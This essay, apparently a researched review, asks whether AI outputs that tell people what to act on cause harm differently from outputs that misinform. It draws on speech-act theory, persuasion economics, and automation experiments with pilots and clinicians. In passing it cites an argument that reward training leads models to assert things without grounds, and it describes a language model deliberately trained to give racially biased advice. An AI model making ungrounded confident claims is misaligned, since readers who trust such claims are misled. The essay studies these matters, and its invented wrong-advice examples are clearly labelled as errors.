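# AI errors that tell people what to do and AI errors that only misinform

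## What separates telling someone to act from telling them something false

People ask AI chatbots for facts and for advice on what to do, such as how much of a drug to take, whether to sign a lease, or which command to run. These chatbots use large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. The models can give people false information or tell them to do things they should not do.

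A person with advanced kidney disease asks two chatbots what to take for back pain. Doctors generally tell such patients to avoid ibuprofen, a common painkiller, because it can damage the kidneys further. One chatbot answers, "400 mg of ibuprofen is safe for people with advanced kidney disease." The other answers, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen." Both answers contain the same medical mistake, and the damage is the same if the patient takes the tablets. But only the first answer is false, because an instruction can't be true or false. The question is whether a wrong instruction is a separate kind of harm or only false information in another form, and whether the people who test and train AI systems should treat it separately.

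A *directive* is an output that tells the reader to take, or not to take, a particular action, whether or not it is phrased as a command. A *descriptive statement* is a claim about how things are that leaves the choice of action to the reader. An *informational error* is a false or misleading descriptive statement. A *directive error* is a directive that the reader would be worse off following. "Worse off" refers to the expected harm at the time of choosing, since sound advice sometimes turns out badly.

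### Assertions and directives

Speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking, has long made a similar distinction. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin distinguished judging that something is so from deciding that it is to be so, and he put advising in the same class as ordering and urging. John Searle reworked Austin's classification in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). In his version, an assertion commits the speaker to something being true, while a directive is an attempt, which can be as mild as a suggestion, to get the hearer to do something.

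Searle explained the difference using what he called direction of fit, with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops in a supermarket from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in the cart. At the exit the two lists are identical, but the detective's list has to match the cart, whereas the cart has to match the wife's list. If both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can simply correct his list, but the man can't fix his mistake by changing his wife's list.

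Direction of fit explains why a wrong instruction from an AI is not false, but it does not explain what makes the instruction wrong. In Searle's story, the husband makes the mistake by failing to follow the list. With a directive error, the problem is that the reader follows the output exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* describes an imperative as satisfied when someone fulfils it, and by that standard "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" succeeds when the patient swallows the tablets. To explain why an instruction is wrong, one has to look at the reader's interests, which Searle brings in when he discusses advice. He wrote that advising someone may be telling them that something is the case, with a bearing on their interests, or telling them to do something because it is in their interest, or both.

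Austin doubted that the difference goes very deep. He asked whether judging a statement true is really a different kind of assessment from judging advice good, since both depend on the facts and on the speaker's knowledge and purposes. "France is hexagonal" is good enough for a general but not for a geographer, so judging even a plain description requires asking what it is for. A shorter argument reaches a similar conclusion. If we rewrite "Take 400 mg" as "You should take 400 mg" and call that sentence false, every directive error becomes an informational error about what the reader should do. Some philosophers treat advice as a kind of assertion, and others treat it as a kind of directive. In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) rejects both views and argues that advising is thinking through another person's problem with them, using several kinds of speech act, while leaving the decision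 to the person who asked.

An instruction can in principle be restated as a factual claim, but that claim is harder to check. To judge "You should take 400 mg", a checker needs to know about the patient's kidneys, her other medicines and her other options for treating the pain, none of which is in a reference book on ibuprofen. An instruction can also be wrong when no fact near it is false. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public, who discussed chatbot answers about vaccines, opioid use disorder and intimate partner violence. The paper lists misinformation and dangerous advice as separate faults. Its example of dangerous advice is a recommendation to set clear boundaries with an abusive partner. One of the professionals warned that announcing boundaries, though it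 sounds reasonable, can provoke further abuse. Twenty people's opinions don't measure harm, but the example shows that checking the facts would miss some errors in instructions.

In some settings, giving any advice is an error. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant only to answer questions about the software. The paper counts a treatment recommendation from this assistant as a possible breach, even when the content is technically correct. This view somewhat resembles the legal distinction between advice and information.

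A language model may not be able to direct anyone to do anything, because for Searle a directive expresses a want, and a model may want nothing. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports arguments that language models cannot perform speech acts, or can perform only assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies to the doubt about assertions that the output can be called "quasi-assertion" if necessary, because the arguments about belief and intention do not by themselves show that the communication is of some inhuman kind. The same reply can be made for directives. A patient who reads "Take 400 mg" is reading an instruction, whether or not anything wanted her to follow it, and the definitions above depend only on what the output tells the reader. They also cover instructions not to act, such as "Don't bother with the emergency room." *Taxonomizing Representational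 Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) likewise counts prohibitions as directives, and notes that directives are common in advice and how-to answers.

### Why grammar is a poor guide

Suppose the patient types, "How much should I take?" and the chatbot replies, "400 mg is safe for you." The reply is phrased as a statement, but it is a directive because it answers her question with a dose and leaves her nothing to work out. If she had instead typed, "I took 400 mg last night. Was that dangerous?", the same reply would describe something she had already done, though she might well read it as permission to do it again tonight.

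When a statement also tells someone to act, philosophers call it an indirect speech act. Searle's example in *Indirect speech acts* (1979) is "I want you to do it", which describes what the speaker wants but is mainly a request. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) has a more relevant example, "The ice is thin". An adult who says this to children at the edge of a pond is describing the ice and also telling them to keep off it.

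Imperatives can seem more directive than they are. "Consider the alternatives" is grammatically a command, but it tells the reader only to think and doesn't specify anything to do afterwards, and "Feel free to ask more questions" is even less directive.

In ordinary advice, a command and a statement of fact are often interchangeable. Habgood-Coote gives "Water your seedlings after you plant them!" and "Watering your seedlings helps them to root" as two ways to give the same advice. According to Indiana University's guide to speech acts, advice can be a statement, a command or a question, and English speakers typically avoid the imperative when giving it. A program that counted imperatives in chatbot answers would therefore miss much of the advice and include some empty phrases.

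Not everyone accepts that indirect speech acts are common, or that they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit. The question may reveal a hope that he will quit without suggesting that he should. Whether it is a suggestion depends on what the speaker intends and whether the hearer can tell. With a chatbot there may be no intention to find, so classifying the output depends more on the user's question. A workable test is whether the output, read as an answer to that question, picks out one action for that user. Two careful readers could still classify a borderline output, such as "Many people in your position take 400 mg", differently.

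### Properties that often travel together

An AI could answer a question about ibuprofen with "Take 400 mg every six hours, it's perfectly safe" or with "Ibuprofen may be all right for some people with kidney disease." If patients followed the first answer more often, the reason could be the instruction, the more confident wording, or the extra detail.

*Directive force* is how strongly an output pushes the reader to act, from "you could" to "you must". *Expressed confidence* is how sure the system sounds. Sounding emphatic does not turn a statement into a directive. Searle noticed that "insist" and "suggest" work equally well with both: one can insist that we go to the movies or insist that the answer is on page 16. An answer can also be high in one property and low in the other. "I'm not certain this is a gas leak, but leave the house now" sensibly combines strong directive force with modest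 confidence, while "Ibuprofen definitely relieves back pain; whether you take it is up to you" is confident but has little directive force.

*Specificity* is how much detail the output gives. "Take something for the pain" and "take 400 mg every six hours for five days" may be equally forceful, but only the second gives the drug's dose and timing. Specificity can also be a hazard in a plain description. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer people looking for information, fails a response that gives specific numerical targets for body or diet. Its scoring rules don't require the response to be phrased as an instruction.

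*Actionability* is how directly a reader can act on an output without further judgment, and it depends largely on force and specificity together. In research on misuse, the word has a different meaning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses it for how much the details in a harmful answer would help a bad actor.

The remaining two properties belong to the action and to the person taking it. *Severity* is how much harm results if someone acts on the error. The same advice, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen," is ordinary for most healthy adults but bad for the patient above. The number of people affected can matter too. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists the breadth of a harm as a separate consideration in the passage that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces.

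*Reversibility* is how far anyone can undo the results. A more severe error is not always harder to undo. Someone who mistakenly sells a large amount of shares can often buy them back the next morning at nearly the same price. Deleted family photographs may have no market value, but no one can recover them if there is no backup.

Severity is the property most likely to confuse a comparison between the two kinds of error, so a fair comparison keeps the stakes equal. People tend to ask for instructions when they have something at stake. A collection of wrong instructions may therefore look worse than a collection of false statements simply because more of the errors are about medicine and fewer are about trivia.

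### The same mistake in four fields

Each row below shows one mistaken belief, both as a statement and as an instruction. The examples are invented and are simpler than recorded incidents.

| Field | The facts | Informational error | Directive error | Can the reader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Ibuprofen can worsen advanced kidney disease | "400 mg of ibuprofen is safe for people with advanced kidney disease." | "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen." | Not reliably; lost kidney function may not return |
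| Law | A tenant has ten days to answer an eviction suit | "Tenants have 30 days to answer an eviction suit." | "Wait three weeks before you file your answer." | Sometimes, if a court agrees to reopen the case |
| Finance | Cashing out a US 401(k) retirement account at 45 usually brings income tax and a 10% penalty | "There is no penalty for cashing out a 401(k) at 45." | "Cash out your 401(k) to pay off your credit card." | Often, by moving the money into another retirement account within 60 days |
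| Code | The command `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted edits to tracked files | "`git reset --hard` keeps your uncommitted edits." | "Run `git reset --hard` to clear the error." | Usually not |

The two errors in each pair share the same facts and the same worst outcome, but they differ in other ways. A tenant who reads that she has 30 days may still file on the second day and lose nothing. The false statement harms her only if she then decides to wait, whereas an instruction to wait already includes that decision. But a false belief can also cause harm later. A programmer who has learned that `git reset --hard` keeps his edits may run it again next month, and may tell his colleagues. Without evidence, it is not obvious which difference matters more.

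### Reward and benchmarks

Whether developers catch either error before release depends a good deal on how they train and test their models. They first train a model to predict text, then usually train it on sample answers, and then on comparisons in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. In the classic method, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each new answer a score, the *reward*. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods learn from the pairs directly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, drew 50 candidate answers to each prompt, scored them with one model for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and used the scores to build pairs, typically with a safe and helpful answer preferred to a harmful one.

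When models are trained on human ratings, the reward reflects raters' tastes as well as their knowledge. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this training produces models that assert things without grounds, such as the time of a meeting when the model cannot see the calendar, because the reward favours giving people an answer. The argument is about expressed confidence, so it would apply to instructions as well as statements.

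A *benchmark* is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. If a question has one right answer, the rule can be to compare the response with an answer key. Requests for advice rarely have one right answer, so a person or another model grades the response against written criteria. Under one of *WildSEEK*'s criteria, a response passes if it explains what a mortgage is and fails if it gives personalised high-stakes guidance with no disclaimer or referral to a professional.

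A score reflects only what the scoring rule covers. For example, a rule that checks each factual sentence against a reference source will mark down "There is no penalty for cashing out a 401(k) at 45," but it won't check "Cash out your 401(k) to pay off your credit card," because that sentence is an instruction.

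## Why wording could matter beyond the facts it conveys

Leaving instructions out of a model's score would matter little unless wrong instructions did more damage than the false statements behind them. They could do more damage if people acted on instructions more often than on statements, or checked them less carefully.

### A formula for expected harm

The expected harm from one piece of advice is

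p × a × (1 − c) × s

Here *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, and *a*, or *follow-through*, is the chance that the reader sets out to act on it. *c* is the chance that she or someone else then catches the error in time, and *s* is the loss if nobody does. A pharmacist raises *c* by asking the kidney patient about her health before selling her ibuprofen.

Rewording the advice does not change s, but it may change a and c. It may also change p, because a sound instruction depends on more facts about the reader than a sound general statement does. The example below keeps p the same for both forms.

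The example uses invented numbers. Suppose that acting on wrong advice loses 100 units, acting on correct advice gains 4, and doing nothing gains 0. Readers follow an instruction 70% of the time and catch 20% of the errors they were about to act on. They act on a description of the same facts 30% of the time and catch 40% of such errors. Checking never leads anyone to reject correct advice.

If 5% of the advice is wrong, each instruction on average gains 0.95 × 0.7 × 4 = 2.66 and loses 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.80, for a net of −0.14. Each description gains 0.95 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.14 and loses 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 0.90, for a net of +0.24.

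| Error rate | Net result of the instruction | Net result of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.21 | +1.01 |
| 4% | +0.45 | +0.43 |
| 5% | −0.14 | +0.24 |
| 10% | −3.08 | −0.72 |

Instructions are better than descriptions when the error rate is below about 4%. At a 1% error rate, a developer who turned every instruction into a description would lose more than half of the benefit.

Follow-through and checking affect this threshold differently. If readers caught 20% of errors in both forms, the instruction would multiply the description's gains and losses by the same factor. It would then be better whenever the advice was worth following on average, which here means at error rates up to 4.8%. But readers check descriptions more, which lowers the threshold to 4.0%. Between those two rates, instructions still do more good than harm, but descriptions do better.

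The threshold also depends heavily on how much harm comes from acting on wrong advice. If it does 10 units of harm instead of 100, the instruction is better at any error rate below about 30%. So even if people follow instructions much more readily than descriptions, a system shouldn't necessarily avoid giving instructions.

All of this assumes that wording changes a and c. There is a serious argument that it should change neither.

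### When a recommendation can replace the facts

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces a theorem about advisers and rational readers with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He can design any investigation, but he has to report its outcome honestly, and the judge knows the design.

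Out of 100 defendants, his best design flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant therefore has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict (the paper assumes that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour). She convicts 60 people, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

If the word "convict" replaces the flag and "acquit" replaces its absence, the judge learns exactly as much as before, so she convicts the same 60 people.

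The general proof works the same way. We group any set of messages by the action they lead the reader to take, then replace each group with the name of that action. The reader now knows less, because she can't tell which message in the group she would have received. But the action was her best choice after every message in the group, so it is still her best choice when she knows only that one of them applied. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) extends the argument to many readers at once.

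If real readers were like this judge, "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen" would be a summary of the evidence. Readers would take the tablets exactly when the full report would have led them to, and a directive error would be a shorter form of informational error.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The reader must know the rule by which the adviser turns facts into messages, and she must revise her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Bergemann and Morris add the assumptions that the adviser can use any such rule, that using information takes the reader no time or effort, that there is only one adviser, and that the setting is static. Someone using a chatbot rarely knows how often it tells people with damaged kidneys to take ibuprofen. Her situation isn't static either, since a fact she learns today may guide her choices later. But using information does take time and effort, so a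 hurried reader may get more from one clear instruction than from three paragraphs of facts.

#### Readers who know something the adviser doesn't

Suppose that 100 people ask a chatbot about ibuprofen, and five of them have advanced kidney disease, which they know about but have not mentioned. "Take 400 mg" suits 95 of them and endangers the other five. "Ibuprofen is fine for most people but can damage diseased kidneys" lets all 100 choose well. The proof fails here because the same message leads different readers to different actions, so no single action can replace it.

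Kamenica and Gentzkow write that their result extends to readers with private information. In Bergemann and Morris's treatment, though, the recommendation must then name an action for each kind of reader, as in "Take 400 mg, unless you have kidney disease, in which case don't." That is still an instruction, but it includes the fact that the shorter one left out. The adviser can instead ask what the reader knows and answer for her case alone, provided the reader has a reason to tell the truth. A chatbot does this when it asks about kidney disease before suggesting a dose.

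#### Readers who want different things

The theorem holds even when the adviser's goals conflict with the reader's, as the example of the prosecutor and the judge shows. It can fail when readers differ from one another and the adviser has to give them all the same answer.

In *A Model of Scientific Communication*, Andrews and Shapiro (2022) compare two ways to judge a scientific report. The first is how well readers would do if they all had to follow it, and the second is how well they would do if each read it and then made their own choice. The difference doesn't matter when readers have the same beliefs and goals, because the scientist can report the best decision.

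For a mixed audience, the two measures can conflict completely. In one of the paper's examples, a trial finds several treatments equally promising. If readers have to follow the report, the scientist should recommend one at random. If they can choose for themselves, it is better to report that the trial was inconclusive, because a patient who already prefers one of the treatments learns that she has no reason to give it up. But for a scientist who wants to protect whichever reader would fare worst, Andrews and Shapiro show that under certain conditions a rule that is best for decisions is also best for communication.

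#### Readers who are not perfectly rational

The theorem still holds under some departures from rationality. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, show exactly when recommendations can replace messages. In the simpler of their two cases, the reader's choice depends only on her beliefs and preferences. Recommendations suffice in this case if and only if the beliefs that support each action have no gaps. For instance, someone who would take a drug at a 20% risk and at a 40% risk must also be willing to take it at 30%.

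In their example of a failure, a chief executive would gain personally from a project but is ashamed to invest unless some possible report could have shown that shareholders gain too. Detailed reports give her that excuse. If the adviser merges them into the single word "invest", and the merged evidence is unfavourable on average, she loses the excuse and may not invest. Here the description has the higher follow-through.

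Other papers also report mixed results. *Persuasive Calibration* proves that the result holds under one kind of bias in how readers interpret messages, although it need not hold under biased reasoning in general. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) studies readers who choose a nearly optimal action, and gives a case in which recommendations alone achieve much less than richer messages.

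Most of these failures happen because a bare instruction leaves something out. Restoring the missing condition would fix the advice to the kidney patient, and it makes little difference whether the corrected advice is phrased as an order. Wording can matter beyond the facts it conveys only if readers respond to being told what to do.

### When disagreeing feels costly

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) proposes a model in which readers do respond in this way. A judge decides whether to jail a defendant or release him before trial, and an algorithm recommends one or the other. The judge learns something from the recommendation, as in the theorem. But being wrong is also worse for her personally if she went against the recommendation.

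Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose jailing a defendant who would neither have offended nor failed to appear does 1 unit of harm, and releasing one who then does either does 3. A judge who minimises expected harm releases anyone whose risk is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Suppose she also counts a loss twice as heavily as a gain, and measures both against the outcome of following the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is equivalent to adding 3 to the harm of a wrong release after a "jail" recommendation, and 1 to the harm of a wrong jailing after a "release" recommendation. Her limit falls to 1/(1 + 3 + 3), about 14%, after "jail" and rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 3 + 1), or 40%, after "release".

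Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after allowing for everything the algorithm's recommendation reveals. She jails him if the algorithm recommended jail and releases him if it recommended release, even though her belief about the facts is the same in both cases.

In the formula, a goes up and c goes down, because the judge gives up evidence of her own that might have exposed a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra penalty grows, people follow recommendations at least as often, and their decisions get no better and can get worse. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. Without the extra penalty, a recommendation that the judge understands correctly can never make her decisions worse on average.

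The model also covers a judge who already sees the algorithm's estimate of the risk. An explicit recommendation based on that estimate gives her no new information, so it can only distort her choice. This case is the closest the theory comes to changing the wording while holding the facts fixed. But a description can cause the same problem, because a doctor may read a high risk score as a recommendation to order a test and feel the same reluctance to go against it.

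How far the model applies to chatbots depends on why people are reluctant to override a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons. One is institutional, such as a doctor's fear of a malpractice suit if she overrides a recommendation and the patient does badly. The other is loss aversion, the psychological tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A patient alone with a chatbot faces no audit or lawsuit, so her reluctance would have to come from loss aversion, and from a particular kind. Murra-Anton and colleagues find that the theorem still holds when readers measure losses against what they expected beforehand. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people instead measure losses against the recommended action, so changing the recommendation changes what counts as a loss.

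The model assumes that the judge and the designer want the same things. If the judge's priorities are worse than the designer's, her reluctance to disagree may improve her decisions. Evidence that recommendations affect more than beliefs has to come from other work, such as Alex Albright's study of bail decisions, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite.

### Instructions that replace the reader's own reasons

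Philosophers of law have a different account of what an instruction does. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks whether anyone can be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. On his view, an authority's directive is a *pre-emptive reason*, rather than one more reason to weigh for or against an action. Kenneth Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes him as saying that the decision "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

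Suppose a pharmacist tells the kidney patient not to take ibuprofen. He has already weighed her pain against the danger to her kidneys. If she added his instruction to her own list of reasons, she would count the danger twice. On Raz's account, she should let the instruction replace those reasons. Raz's condition for legitimate authority, the normal justification thesis, is that she is more likely to do what she has most reason to do by following the instruction than by relying on her own judgment.

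A reader who treats a directive this way stops doing her own checking, which lowers c. That is sensible if the source makes fewer mistakes than she would, but she has to be able to tell whether it does. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines the requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A patient can look up whether a pharmacist has a licence, but she can't easily find out how often a chatbot gets questions like hers wrong, and she can learn little about that from a fluent answer.

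Raz's theory is about when deference is justified, so it does not predict that people will defer to a chatbot. Philosophers also dispute whether directives replace other reasons. Some argue that a directive is only a very weighty reason, which other reasons can still outweigh. For example, suppose the patient remembers that her kidney specialist once warned her about painkillers, and then reads "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen." If she treats the instruction as one more reason, a strong enough warning will stop her, but if she lets it replace her other reasons, she may never weigh the warning.

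People can also defer to statements. Someone who trusts her doctor completely may accept "ibuprofen is safe for you" without weighing the evidence, and philosophers have built accounts of authority over belief that parallel Raz's account of authority over action. If people defer in both cases, c falls because they trust the source, so rewording an instruction as a statement would not restore the missing check.

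### Resistance to being told

Commands can also backfire. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the best-known explanation in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). According to Brehm, when people feel that someone is threatening a freedom they believe they have, they want to restore it. They may do the opposite of what they were told, or find a forbidden option more attractive. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the pressure is greater. People could therefore be less likely to follow the advice "you must take this" than "you could take this".

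Lower follow-through would make wrong instructions less dangerous but correct ones less useful. In the invented example, suppose that a blunt command cut follow-through to 20% while readers still caught 40% of errors. A wrong command would then do 12 units of harm on average, compared with 18 for a wrong description. A correct command would bring a benefit of only 0.8 units, compared with 1.2 for a correct description. The formula for expected harm omits this lost benefit because it counts only the damage from wrong advice that people act on. When the correct advice is to leave a house that may be filling with gas, resistance to the command could be the more serious problem.

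Reactance probably matters less when people ask for instructions. Someone who types "How much should I take?" is asking for a dose and is unlikely to feel that the answer takes a choice away from her. She has more reason to object if she asks how ibuprofen works and is told to take it. Recommendation dependence and reactance could therefore both occur, in different people or settings, and cancel out to an average effect near zero.

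### Three tests of a distinct axis

A property of AI outputs is worth measuring separately if it adds information beyond accuracy, expressed confidence and severity. Directive force would have to pass three tests.

Wording matters beyond the facts it conveys only if it changes behaviour when the content stays the same. This is hard to test because an instruction also carries information. A reader who sees "Take 400 mg" can reasonably infer that the system judged the drug safe for her. If people follow the instruction more often than they act on a vague description, they may only be responding to that extra evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests a fairer experiment. All participants see the same risk estimate, stated with the same confidence and detail, and know the cut-off at which the system recommends acting. A random half also see the recommendation. They could already have worked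 it out, so any difference in what the two groups do comes from being told. If there is no difference, the economists' theorem is a good enough guide to that setting.

Directive force also has to help predict harm once accuracy, confidence and severity are known. People might follow instructions more often than they act on statements, but only on trivial matters, or they might still catch the dangerous mistakes. A researcher could test this by collecting AI answers and records of what happened to the people who read them, predicting harm from those three properties, and checking whether adding directive force improves the prediction. The analysis should separate wrong answers from correct ones, because greater follow-through makes wrong answers more harmful and correct ones more useful. It should not control for follow-through, because this is one of the main ways an instruction could cause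 harm, and controlling for it would hide the effect the researcher is looking for.

Finally, a separate category for directive errors adds little unless they call for a different remedy. If getting the facts right were the only way to prevent wrong instructions, developers could concentrate on accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess describe remedies that leave the system's knowledge unchanged. A designer can give a recommendation less often when people are too reluctant to override it, or let the system answer "don't know" in borderline cases. They prove that a person and an algorithm together can do at least as well as either would alone if this neutral option is available and mistakes made after it carry no extra penalty. Training could apply the same idea through a reward that favours an instruction only when the chance of error is below some threshold. In the invented example with a 5% error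 rate, switching from instructions to descriptions raises the average result from −0.14 to +0.24 without correcting any facts, though there would be no gain if wording affected neither a nor c.

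## Experiments with pilots and clinicians

Cockpit designers had to choose between describing and instructing long before chatbots existed. A *status display* shows the state of the aircraft or its surroundings, such as where ice has built up, and leaves the response to the pilot, so it is descriptive. A *command display* shows the response, such as what to do with the flaps and engines, so it is directive. Experiments with these displays, and later ones with doctors, are mainly relevant to the first of the three tests, which is whether being told what to do changes behaviour when the content stays the same.

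### Status displays and command displays

In an early comparison, *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury trained 32 people to identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and divided them into four groups. One group had no help. The other three had an imperfect computer aid that gave them information about each aircraft, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was right, all three versions helped by about the same amount. When it was wrong, performance suffered least in the group that saw only the information. With so few people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences.

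A later experiment tested the idea on 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and in kinds of icing that the pilots didn't know well.

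This comparison is fairer than many later ones because the same misjudgment about the ice can produce both the false report and the wrong command. The extra loss from wrong commands is therefore unlikely to come from a bigger mistake about the facts. But false status reports also did harm, so the two kinds of error differed in how much harm they did.

The extra loss may occur because a command is harder to check. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare the report with how the aircraft is handling. If she reads only a command, she first has to work out what the computer concluded about the ice. In the formula for expected harm, this would lower *c*, the chance of catching the error, even if pilots were equally willing to act on both displays.

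A recommendation can also change what people believe about the situation. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested three versions of a flight-planning program on 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In the simplest version, users sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also ask for a route within certain limits, such as no heavy turbulence. The third proposed a route without being asked. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* reports that the dispatchers did the same experiment as the pilots.

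When a recommendation came early in a person's own work on a problem, it influenced how that person judged the situation and compared the alternatives. Smith and colleagues found that the program could push people strongly towards a poor decision if it met a case its designers hadn't foreseen and made a poor recommendation. Among the pilots, one version led four times as many to accept a poor change to the flight. However, the versions also differed in how much of the planning the computer did, so wording alone doesn't explain the result.

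In another experiment, recommendations changed people's actions but not their beliefs. Naval officers trained in air warfare looked at a map of an airspace, detailed data about one aircraft and a set of possible responses, which the researchers varied. The officers tended to order the responses they were shown, and highly experienced officers did so as much as the others. But the responses shown did not affect the officers' separate ratings of how threatening the aircraft was.

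McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this pattern, and reluctance to go against advice could explain it, but the naval researchers concluded that the list worked more like a memory aid. An officer may order a response simply because the list reminds him of it, and a list of options could remind him without recommending any of them.

### Stages of automation

Researchers who study automation often divide it into four stages. A hospital system can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or carry the treatment out, for example with an infusion pump. The first two stages produce descriptive statements, and directives begin at the third.

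Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared automated aids that suggested what to do with aids that only organised information. In a simulated military task, 18 participants chose which unit should engage which target. When the automation was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it was making suggestions than if it was organising information. When it was right only 60% of the time, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy. One possible reason is that people stop checking suggestions from a system that is usually right. If so, wrong suggestions could become more dangerous as a system improves, though there would also be fewer of them.

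A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of human performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation of +0.51) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that selected an action.

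The −0.90 is weaker evidence against automated instructions than its size suggests. Only two of the six experiments contributed to it, and it measures how well people did the task by hand after the automation had broken down completely, not the effect of wrong advice. That matters for someone who has relied on an AI for months and then loses access to it, but in a directive error the system keeps working and gives a bad instruction. The meta-analysis counted cases of people following wrong advice under a broader heading, loss of awareness of the situation. More automation went with less awareness, but the correlation was only −0.29, and the individual experiments had conflicting results.

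Students were the subjects in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from data on simpler tasks.

### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, used a language model to test both kinds of output. They recruited 438 clinicians from the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the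 man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group made these decisions without AI. The other four saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the biased version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The unbiased version suggested it equally often for each race and religion.

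Half of the groups with AI saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The others saw "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence" whenever the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

The table gives the size of each group and the odds ratio for following advice to call the police. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means people called the police more often when the model suggested it.

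| What participants saw | Clinicians | Odds ratio | Non-experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 102 | – | 108 | – |
| Recommendations from the unbiased model | 87 | 2.74 | 114 | 2.87 |
| Recommendations from the biased model | 90 | 2.82 | 103 | 3.82 |
| Flags from the unbiased model | 80 | 1.57 | 94 | 1.18 |
| Flags from the biased model | 79 | 0.87 | 97 | 0.99 |

Suppose a clinician would call the police in 30% of cases when the model suggests medical help. An odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55% when the model recommends calling the police, and an odds ratio of 0.87 would lower it to about 27% when the model raises a flag.

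People who saw the biased model's recommendations also treated the men unequally. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. Adam and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in the group without AI or in the groups that saw flags.

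The evidence that flags reduced follow-through is stronger than the evidence that they removed the bias. For the biased model, the uncertainty ranges for the follow-through odds ratios with recommendations and with flags don't overlap, among either clinicians or non-experts. The estimates of racial bias are less precise. Among clinicians, the plausible range for the odds ratio of calling the police on an African-American man was 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags. These ranges overlap widely, so much of the apparent difference could be chance.

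Flags weakened the influence of the unbiased model too. The odds ratio fell from 2.74 to 1.57 for clinicians and from 2.87 to 1.18 for non-experts, and the latter is not significantly different from no effect. Non-experts seem to have mostly ignored the flags from both models. That protected them from the biased model, but they also gained little from the unbiased one, much as if they had no system at all.

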